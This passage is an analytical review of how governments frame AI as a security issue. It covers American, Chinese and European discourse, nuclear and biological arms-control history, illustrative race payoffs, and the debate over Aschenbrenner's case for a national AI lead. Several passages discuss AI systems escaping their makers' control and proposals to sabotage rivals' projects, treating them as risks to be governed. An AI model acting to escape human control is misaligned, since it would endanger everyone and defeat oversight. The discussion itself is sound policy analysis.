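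Officials can also cite a risk to justify excessive security measures. Police can stop watching a gang once its members are in prison, but the conditions that might one day allow a catastrophe are everywhere and never entirely disappear. Hobson and Corry warn that if officials treat such open-ended risks as urgently as a threat to survival, security measures could spread into almost every part of life. For AI, that might mean monitoring every large computer and everyone who knows how to train a model.

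### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined which of these descriptions Americans used for AI. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, from scientific and technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They used the program Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

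"Security" was the most common of the codes they list, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. Combinations of codes are more informative. The percentages below are approximate and calculated from their counts.

| Code | Times it appeared with "regulation" | Times it appeared with "militarisation" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66 (6%) | 27 (2%) |
| Threat | 7 (2%) | 11 (3%) |
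| Adversary | 1 (under 1%) | 18 (7%) |

Writers who discussed risks were more likely to discuss regulation, while those who discussed adversaries were more likely to discuss military uses. The code "catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarisation". In these texts at least, the prospect of catastrophe did not lead writers to call for military involvement.

The contrast is clearest between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mostly described a rival that might overtake the United States, and Biden's 2023 executive order, which mostly described dangers for agencies to manage. Congress had created the commission to advise lawmakers and the president. Its report, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date to 2019, refers to China 696 times. Militarisation made up 10.67% of all the codings in the report and regulation 3.34%,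 compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in the executive order.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells plausibly suggest that each body's mandate shaped the way it wrote, but the two documents also had different purposes. An executive order instructs agencies, so we would expect it to discuss rules. The commission's assigned subject was national security. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service had an even higher share of militarisation, 43.7%, although the service is a research office with no military or intelligence role. Its report was about AI and national security, so the topic probably explains much of the figure.

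Politics may also have mattered. Most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's presidency. But Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was closer to the language of risk, and the researchers call the evidence on this point inconclusive. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department statement from September 2024, did not treat AI as a security matter.

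Most of the scientists and technical organisations wanted to protect humanity, while the security bodies wanted to protect the nation. These positions fit a framework from *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann, 2016), which classifies arguments by whom the speaker wants to protect and whether the speaker describes a threat or a risk.

| Whom the text would protect | Mostly a threat | Mostly a risk |
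|---|---|---|
| The nation or its allies | The National Security Commission's report; Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Biden's executive order |
| Humanity | The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction | Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists |

Aschenbrenner is the main exception among the experts. He wanted to protect the US-led "free world", particularly from China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that professional interests may have influenced his views, since he had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm. At least one writer who dismissed existential risk from AI also spoke for humanity, because they still thought AI posed smaller dangers to the whole world.

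Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as a claim about a threat because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. But another reader could reasonably move it one column to the right, because its single sentence uses the word "risk", also compares AI with pandemics and contains no request for emergency powers.

The choice of texts limits what the counts can prove. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample can't show how much of officials' discussion of AI concerns danger. Their sample of scientists included the Center for AI Safety and the International Dialogues, whose purpose is to warn about dangers to everyone. Engineers at defence companies would probably have spoken for humanity less often. Long documents also contribute more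 coded passages to the totals than short ones, and the article reports no test of whether a second coder would have labelled them the same way.

Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, and they recommend managing AI as a risk. That gives them some reason to favour the language of Biden's order. But a few disputed labels could not account for the sixfold differences between the order and the commission's report. The study is good evidence that American institutions described AI danger in very different ways before 2025, but much weaker evidence about why they did so or whether the wording affected their actions.

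### China and Europe

The Chinese government has also presented AI as a matter of security, though to a somewhat different audience than in the American study. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government did so to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. It could draw on long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power, and tension with other great powers. This suggests that even an authoritarian government finds it worthwhile to persuade people that AI is a security matter.

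Zeng argues that the Chinese government uses the language of security to promote AI development, not to restrain it. Zeng thinks this strategy could backfire by making Chinese AI policy more inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the country's AI industry. Much of the American talk about China also uses security as a reason to develop AI, so a government that says it takes AI seriously as a security issue may not intend to restrain it.

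Zeng and the team of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree that national rivalry encourages governments to securitise AI. But Zeng relied on official Chinese discourse and did not use the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later applied, so comparing the two countries' percentages would not show which one securitises AI more. Zeng's article also predates ChatGPT and the widespread public debate about extinction.

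Chinese leaders speak for humanity on other subjects. Xi Jinping often refers to "a community of a shared future for humankind", and Vuori quotes him as saying that no country can solve a global problem alone. But Vuori looked for Chinese arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity and found none, although China officially supports abolishing them. He also found that China treats climate change more as a matter of international politics than of national security. A leader can evidently talk about humanity's future for years without accepting the emergency measures that securitising it would bring.

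The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, instead treats AI systems as technologies that can violate people's fundamental rights, according to Bodong Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China. The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and requires checks before some of them reach the market. Zhang argues that the three powers use similar words, such as "safety" and "accountability", but fail to coordinate because they lack a shared idea of what they are regulating. If so, diplomats could agree on a statement about safe AI while the Americans were thinking about Chinese competition, the Chinese about the stability of their political system, and the Europeans about a citizen whom a computer had wrongly refused a loan.

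American and Chinese officials can also strengthen each other's case for treating AI as a security matter. A Chinese official who wants provinces and companies to invest more in AI can quote an American commission that names China as the rival, and an American official can cite China's published ambition to lead the world in AI. Neither has such a convenient document to cite when the danger is an AI system, built in any country, that escapes its makers' control.

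## Great-power rivalry and the precedent of nuclear weapons

Other technologies endangered everyone before AI did, and governments agreed on controls for some of them. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often do too little when human survival is at stake. He concluded that the great powers protect humanity when they agree about a danger, and fail to when they fear one another more than the danger.

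### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears wanted to explain what he called *macrosecuritisation failure*. This happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive, but states do too little to reduce the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which relies heavily on Sears to critique Aschenbrenner's essay, quotes this definition and lists the ten cases Sears compared, counting four as at least partly successful.

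| Danger | Outcome | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy after 1945 | Failure | The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | Most countries joined a 1968 treaty against new nuclear powers |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | A 1972 convention banned them |
| Nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) | Partial success | The superpowers' leaders declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and later cut their arsenals |
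| The ozone hole | Partial success | A 1987 agreement led countries to phase out most of the chemicals responsible |
| Global warming | Failure | A 1992 treaty set no binding cuts in emissions |
| Abolition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared one, but few took emergency measures |
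| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Governments fully met none of their twenty targets for 2020 |
| AI | Failure up to 2023 | Governments agreed no binding international limits |

In his thesis, Nathan Sears examined three cases closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, reproduces the abstract. Sears argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the outcome depends on the great powers. Within each one, supporters of a humanity narrative compete with supporters of a national-security narrative. Which narrative leaders accept depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what the leaders believe about the threats. When these conditions favour the national-security narrative, leaders fear the rival more than the danger to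 everyone.

In another paper, Sears defined a great power as a state whose capabilities could threaten humanity's existence, which left only the United States, Russia and China. By this definition, the states whose restraint matters most also have the most reason to fear each other.

The dates in the table fit poorly with the simple claim that great-power rivalry prevents cooperation. All four partial successes came during the Cold War, while governments settled for a weak climate treaty in 1992, when rivalry between great powers was unusually low. Rivals can evidently cooperate when an agreement doesn't change their relative positions. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both wanted to keep smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither fell behind the other by cooperating on this.

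This explanation also risks being circular. Almost any government's archives contain both narratives, so historians may infer from the failure of talks that the national-security narrative prevailed, then use that to explain the failure. Sears's three conditions reduce this risk because researchers can assess them before knowing the outcome. But with only ten cases, three conditions leave a lot of room to fit the explanation to the outcomes.

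### The plan to control atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on controlling atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and had only a handful. That March a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan based largely on the ideas of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

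The group didn't think inspectors alone could enforce a ban, because a country can use much of the same equipment to make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country caught running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert everyone else and gain no great lead.

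President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes the opening of Baruch's speech on 14 June 1946: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." This is a clear example of a humanity narrative. But Baruch had added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

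Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy all existing ones within three months, and then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. On 1 July, with the talks under way, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

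Each government had a reasonable objection to the other's proposal. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the American head start as a key reason the proposals failed, since Soviet leaders wouldn't stop trying to build a bomb until the United States gave up its own.

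Sears's conditions fit this case well. The balance of power was changing fast after the war, and everyone knew the American monopoly would be temporary. The scientists who wanted international control mostly began campaigning after finishing their wartime work, when they had lost much of their access to officials.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed efforts to control nuclear technology from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical schemes for control could win broad support, but that this support could be fragile and cynical. A government can call for control in public while insisting on terms that its rival is bound to refuse. A leader's warning at a summit that AI threatens all humanity is therefore weak evidence of what that leader would give up to reduce the threat.

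### A ban without inspectors

The talks on biological weapons went better. Britain proposed a separate treaty on them in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty in 1971, and the two superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

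Several things had changed since 1946. The superpowers had large nuclear arsenals and were trying to reduce tension, so the balance of power was steadier. The biologist Matthew Meselson had influence with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Above all, American officials had concluded that germ weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, but might attract poor countries. The United States was therefore giving up weapons it hardly wanted, and it stood to gain if others did the same.

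In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute that disputes some of Sears's thesis, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. The Soviet Union violated it by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Of the two superpowers, the treaty therefore constrained only the United States, which had already lost interest in the weapons. The convention had no inspectors to discover the Soviet programme, and when an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat.

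Belfield suggests that the 1972 treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles is a better example of great powers cooperating. The superpowers agreed to it when each feared that if one side built a missile shield, the other would build more missiles. They could count large radars and missile launchers by satellite, but could not have counted flasks of anthrax that way. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

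### Why both sides race

A made-up example shows how two governments can each choose to race although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose racing improves a state's relative position by 10 and worsens its rival's by 10. If both race, these effects cancel out. Each racer also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each state would lose *L*. If *L* is 100, each racer imposes an expected loss of 5 on each state. The table gives the result for one state.

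| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −15 |
| **State races** | +5 | −10 |

The state does better by 5 if it races, whatever the rival does. The rival can make the same calculation, so both race and each ends up with −10, when both could have had 0.

Racing gives a state 10 but adds 0.05*L* in risk, so a state benefits from racing whenever *L* is below 200. If both states race, each loses 0.10*L*, so both are worse off whenever *L* is above zero. When *L* is above 200, a state that understands the danger will hold back even if its rival races.

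Doubt about the danger can reverse that choice. Suppose *L* is 300. An official who is sure of the danger expects to lose 15 and gain 10 by racing, and decides against it. An official who thinks the danger has an even chance of being real expects to lose only 7.5, and races. At this value of *L*, officials need to be more than two-thirds sure before they hold back. If only one government is convinced, it loses 10 in relative position and also bears an expected loss of 15 from the other's racing. It therefore has a strong reason to persuade its rival of the danger, which gives the rival some reason to suspect a trick.

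In this example, Sears's national-security narrative raises the perceived value of winning. If officials come to believe that winning is worth 30, racing seems worthwhile to them until *L* reaches 600. The humanity narrative draws attention to *L*, but a government may still count only its own country's losses. If a disaster caused a worldwide loss of 4,000, a country that bore 4% of it would lose only 160, which is not enough to stop it from racing.

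*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against regulating AI. At a summit in Paris in 2025, for instance, Vice President Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" using AI as a weapon. In the example, a regulator who proposes a six-month delay has to justify losing position relative to rivals, and the evidence for *L* is disputed.

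Racing differs from free riding because a free rider adds no danger and is happy for others to pay, while each state in a race increases the danger. A state that holds back alone gets a payoff of −15, and its rival gets +5. Sharing the cost of safety research wouldn't help much with this problem, because a state also needs to know that its rival has stopped racing.

An agreement to hold back can work if each side has a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. If each side will start racing when it discovers that the other has cheated, the chance of detection needed depends on *L*, the weight a government gives to the disaster. With *L* at 100, a side that cheats gains 5 if undetected and loses 10 if caught, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in three. With *L* at 20, it gains 9 or loses 2, so cheating is worthwhile if the chance is below about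 82%. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable when governments fear the disaster less. Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons were worth having, and the treaty banning them provided for no inspections.

### How a weapon becomes hard to give up

The race is a better explanation for why states build a dangerous technology than for why they keep it once everyone knows the danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026, *European Journal of International Relations*) builds on Sears's work to explain why states still have nuclear weapons.

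International control of nuclear weapons failed partly because people in the 1940s disagreed about how serious the threat was. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some even wanted a world government. But Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had organised their armed forces and alliances around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. Governments could control a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects. By the time they do, the technology is harder to control.

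The other part of the explanation is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though far worse if they happen. On this view, a government that gave up its weapons might make major wars more likely again.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, which is within the range of published estimates. The risk is then about 4% over a four-year term and about 63% over a century. Suppose also that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 units, and that disarming would mean a one-off loss of 10 units for the government that did it. Disarming would let that government avoid an expected loss of only 4 units during its own term, so it sensibly declines. Its successors face the same choice and also decline, although accepting the loss of 10 at the start would have avoided a 63% chance of losing 100 over the century.

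This calculation would change if the bomb prevented enough ordinary wars in every term, because later governments would benefit too. Rendall argues in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that deterrence is unfair even if it works as its defenders say, because it gives people alive now "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves a later generation to deal with the aftermath of the war that eventually comes. A defender of deterrence could reply that some of those later people would otherwise have died in conventional wars, or would never have been born.

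The 2026 article also draws on Cold War and more recent surveys of nuclear fear. They suggest that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but that most don't name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues gave two main reasons for this. People saw nuclear war as a distant worry, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. They also felt they could do nothing about nuclear war.

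It is surprising that people put nuclear war in the distant future if AI is easy to neglect mainly because it lacks a date, a precedent and an enemy. Nuclear war has an enemy, and it has a precedent in Hiroshima, pictures of which have been widely seen. A missile could arrive within the hour, so these people can't have been judging distance by how soon a war could start. Perhaps a danger that has been present for decades without happening comes to feel remote. Helplessness may matter more, both here and in the public's response to extinction warnings about AI.

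Governments spent enormous sums on nuclear forces. Having an enemy and a precedent made it easy to justify more weapons, but did much less to advance disarmament. If people came to associate the danger of AI with a rival state, their government could respond by expanding its own AI programme.

### Explanations that don't depend on rivalry

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that scholars have explained these failures with one-off reasons and overlooked how states think about time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's future may end, but sovereign states depend on the assumption that the future will continue indefinitely. Governments make this assumption when they borrow money for fifty years or claim a border in perpetuity.

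Someone who says humanity will end unless states give up control of atomic energy is also challenging the system of sovereign states. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that officials who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, or interpret it as compatible with an endless future. An official can do this without denying the danger, by treating nuclear weapons as something to manage forever with deterrence and the occasional treaty.

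Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in the climate debates from 1987 to 1992. The climate case is stronger evidence because the Cold War was ending, and by Sears's theory governments should have achieved more than they did. The agreement on the ozone layer is harder for them to explain. Governments accepted that ordinary chemicals could damage life across the planet, and they phased them out. Doing so didn't require transforming the system of states, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. But then the low cost of the remedy may fully explain the agreement, without any theory of time. It is also hard to tell whether an official has "eternalized" a threat or has honestly concluded that people can manage it.

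*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that two obstacles prevent strong agreements when a technology is new. States don't know what the technology will do or who will gain from it, and their capacities are unequal. A country that expects to lead has less reason to accept limits than one that expects to follow. These obstacles weaken with time, but by then companies and governments have adapted to the existing rules. States may make those rules more binding, but they change little about what the rules require.

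The article's cases are nuclear power and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things), neither of which is mainly a contest between enemies. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed on a reactor safety convention that relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. If the article is right, international rules for AI would probably be weak at first and stay weak in substance, even if the United States and China were on good terms. Both this article and the 2026 article on lock-in describe a missed opportunity, but this one's explanation doesn't depend on anyone believing that the technology keeps them safe.

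Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves, so disarmament would threaten their identity even if it made them safer. South Africa may illustrate this, since it dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as apartheid was ending. But it had also lost much of its reason for having them, because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was nearly over. Lewis-Jones thinks states will protect humanity only if they come to see this as part of their own national security. There is some hope that they will, since a nuclear war would destroy the states that fought it along with everyone else.

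### How well the comparison fits AI

Nuclear history strongly influences how people think about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the work of scholars who use the analogy, some of whom adapt deterrence to rivalry over AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Whether they are probably depends on which part of nuclear history people draw on.

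The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is how leaders respond when they believe the warnings. A leader who understood what an atomic bomb could do had more reason to want one, because only another bomb seemed likely to deter a nuclear attack. A leader who was sure that nobody could control a superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first, because it would harm its builder too. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore do much more to restrain AI development than it did to restrain nuclear weapons. Doubt is also more harmful with AI, because a leader who expects to stay in control will see superintelligence mainly as a source of power.

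The starting positions also differ from those of 1946. *Against Aschenbrenner* points out that no country has superintelligence yet, and neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning a race to it. Both might prefer to forgo it and keep the present balance of power. That option did not exist in 1946, because the United States already had the bomb. This advantage over 1946 would shrink if either country took a clear lead. The essay also answers the objection that there is too little time for such an agreement by noting that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to draw up and negotiate. But those negotiations failed, so they don't show how long it would take to reach an agreement.

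Checking an agreement on AI might be easier than checking one on germ weapons. Developers train the most advanced systems in large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments could limit how companies develop and release such systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, an agreement could hold even between governments that fear the danger only moderately, as in the example where a one-in-three chance of detection was enough. The main difficulty is that a finished AI model is a computer file, and inspectors can't easily find every copy.

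Some strategists would rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper describes this as already the default situation. In the race example, a state that expected to lose 6 from sabotage would gain only 4 overall from racing, so it would race only if *L* were below 80. The threat of sabotage could restrain even leaders who don't believe in loss of control. But peace would then depend on each government judging its rival's progress correctly, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent.

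Dependence on AI could develop much faster than dependence on nuclear weapons did, because businesses and armed forces can use AI every day and would notice its loss at once, while nuclear weapons mostly sit unused. A government that discovered a serious danger five years from now might find that hospitals, banks and its own ministries relied on the systems in question.

Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from *transition risks*, which end once people have come through a change. Nuclear war is a state risk. Many people think of superintelligence as a transition risk, because the danger should pass if developers learn to make it safe. According to the 2026 article on lock-in, however, making AI safe could be a long and untidy effort, more like fighting disease in general than eradicating polio, and a solution that worked for one system might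 not last.

If so, the calculation about postponement also applies to AI, with generations of models in place of years. Suppose each generation carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and developers released four generations a year. The total risk would reach 63% in 25 years, instead of the 100 years it would take at 1% a year. Any single release might still look like a reasonable gamble, especially to the company that would profit from it.

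Rivals can still hold talks. In September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Sears's theory allows for such talks, since he thought leaders' beliefs could change the outcome.

An agreement between two powers may not last if a third catches up. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal was too small given China's nuclear build-up. China was never a party to the treaty. An American and Chinese limit on AI would have the same weakness if developers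 in a third country came close to matching the most advanced systems.

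## Whether the national-security narrative helps or harms

People who fear losing control of AI disagree about whether to encourage governments to see it as a matter of national security. One argument for doing so is that a government can protect its own people even if it can't reach an agreement with its rivals. Security agencies also have money, legal authority and a sense of urgency, and some of their work to protect one country makes others safer too.

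### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give biology as an example of a national measure with wide benefits. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon could make AI companies limit what their models can do in biology, and make firms that sell made-to-order DNA check their orders more strictly. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic would protect other countries too. Many governments might share the motive, because states want a monopoly on large-scale violence, and AI that arms private groups or escapes control threatens that monopoly in China as much as in the United States.

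Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider protecting model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the system. The US government might make its leading companies guard their weights so that China can't copy them, and the same precautions would keep out criminals and terrorists. However, they wouldn't stop anyone from misusing models whose weights companies choose to publish. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) openly in 2023.

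Biological weapons are the example with a known outcome. The United States gave them up for its own reasons before there was a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that a government can usually get its own agencies to act more easily than it can start an international effort, so national action may be a sensible first step. They also believe the American decision lowered the world's risk of biological attack, but that is less certain because the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme.

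| Measure | Why a government might want it for itself | Effect on other countries | Would it want a rival to do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI help with dangerous biology, and checks on DNA orders | Makes it harder for terrorists to start an epidemic | Safer | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Stops a rival from copying its best AI | Safer from criminals and terrorists | Partly, since it would also lose the chance to spy |
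| Giving up its own biological weapons | Keeps the methods from spreading to its enemies | Safer, especially if others follow | Yes |
| A crash programme to build superintelligence first | Gives it a military lead | More dangerous if developers neglect safety | No |

The last measure has official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence.

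### Aschenbrenner's case for a national lead

The best-known argument for such a programme is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he had raised concerns about security, according to Aalborg University, which set parts of the essay as required reading. His investment fund has since grown to over $1.5 billion.

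In the chapter summaries in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls controlling AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He also expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. In his view, the AI companies were not on track to protect their secrets from foreign states, and the US government would step in with its own project by 2027 or 2028.

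Aschenbrenner argues that a larger American lead over China would leave more time for safety. If the United States is only a month or two ahead, its developers can hardly stop when a test goes wrong. With a lead of a year or two, they could spend an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous point and still finish first. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

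This plan addresses Bostrom's public-good problem. A country keeps most of the benefit of a military lead, so it will fund one without waiting for others, and it could use part of the lead to make AI safer for everyone. A government could also order a delay that no single company would risk while its competitors carried on. People who think a treaty is hopeless and superintelligence is only a few years away may see no other plan that could work in time.

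### What officials would do with a lead

In *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024), Gideon Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe. By his count, Aschenbrenner's essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. Word counts can be misleading, and Aschenbrenner did devote a chapter to controlling superintelligence. But he also wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China or another adversary stealing the weights of an AI system able to do AI research.

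Futerman's more important objection is that officials who think national survival depends on supremacy may keep racing even when they are far ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was ahead.

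The benefit of protecting the American lead depends heavily on whether officials use it for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each month of delay for safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk. If spies have cut the lead to two months, developers can lower the risk to about 18% by using both months for safety work. If better security preserves a twelve-month lead, they can lower it to about 11% by using the whole year. In either case, the risk stays at 20% if they use none of the lead for safety work.

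Now suppose the talk of a race that persuaded the government to improve security also makes developers hurry, so the risk starts at 30%. If they spend all twelve months on safety, the risk falls to about 16%, slightly better than with no protection and no race. If they spend six, it falls to 22%. For the policy to do any good, they would have to spend ten of the twelve months on safety while their government was telling them that every month counted.

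A large lead could also provoke a war. Futerman, like Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, points out that a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres first. Futerman adds that war seems to be the default outcome of *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. A game's outcome mostly reflects what its designers and players already believe, but if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, China would have a strong reason to attack before that happened.

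Futerman accepts that protecting model weights is useful, but thinks governments could require it through ordinary politics, along with technical standards and tests of new models. This would avoid the dangers of a race and is clearly the better route for governments that act in time. But ordinary politics often fails to deliver even cheap protection, as it did with pandemic prevention after COVID-19. Someone who expects the same with AI has a reason to accept some of the risks of security language.

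Futerman also suggests that without a security panic, governments might never pay the enormous cost of building superintelligence, so the danger would arrive later. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because private companies have kept building huge data centres with their own and their investors' money.

### Security as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines how companies and politicians use the idea of an AI race. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could harm competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The argument predates the current race. For a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg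 prepared notes warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if three things are true, and he doubts all of them: that the country's lead will last, that safety rules would slow its developers substantially, and that being first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

On the first, he cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about three times as long. Abiri is probably right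 that a lead won't last, but a defender of racing could reply that a country needs only a short lead at the right moment.

Abiri notes that British financial firms in a special testing scheme obtained authorisation 40% faster than through the regulator's usual process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. These cases show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than having no rules, which is the comparison an AI company will make. Abiri himself gives an example of costly rules, the Dodd-Frank Act on American banks. He is more convincing when he says that the design of a rule affects how much it slows anyone down. A requirement to report test results, for instance, might take a few people a few weeks.

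He thinks the case for racing fails most badly on the third condition. If developers race without safeguards, dangerous systems will leak, and hostile governments will get them without having to build them. Leaks can happen quickly. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A country also gains little from being first if it can't control what it has built.

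Abiri argues entirely in terms of national security. He wants stricter rules because he thinks they would make each country safer, while the companies he criticises appeal to national security to reach the opposite conclusion. Legislators who care only about their own country could accept his argument, provided they believe AI is as dangerous as a rival country.

### Worry about AI and support for military AI

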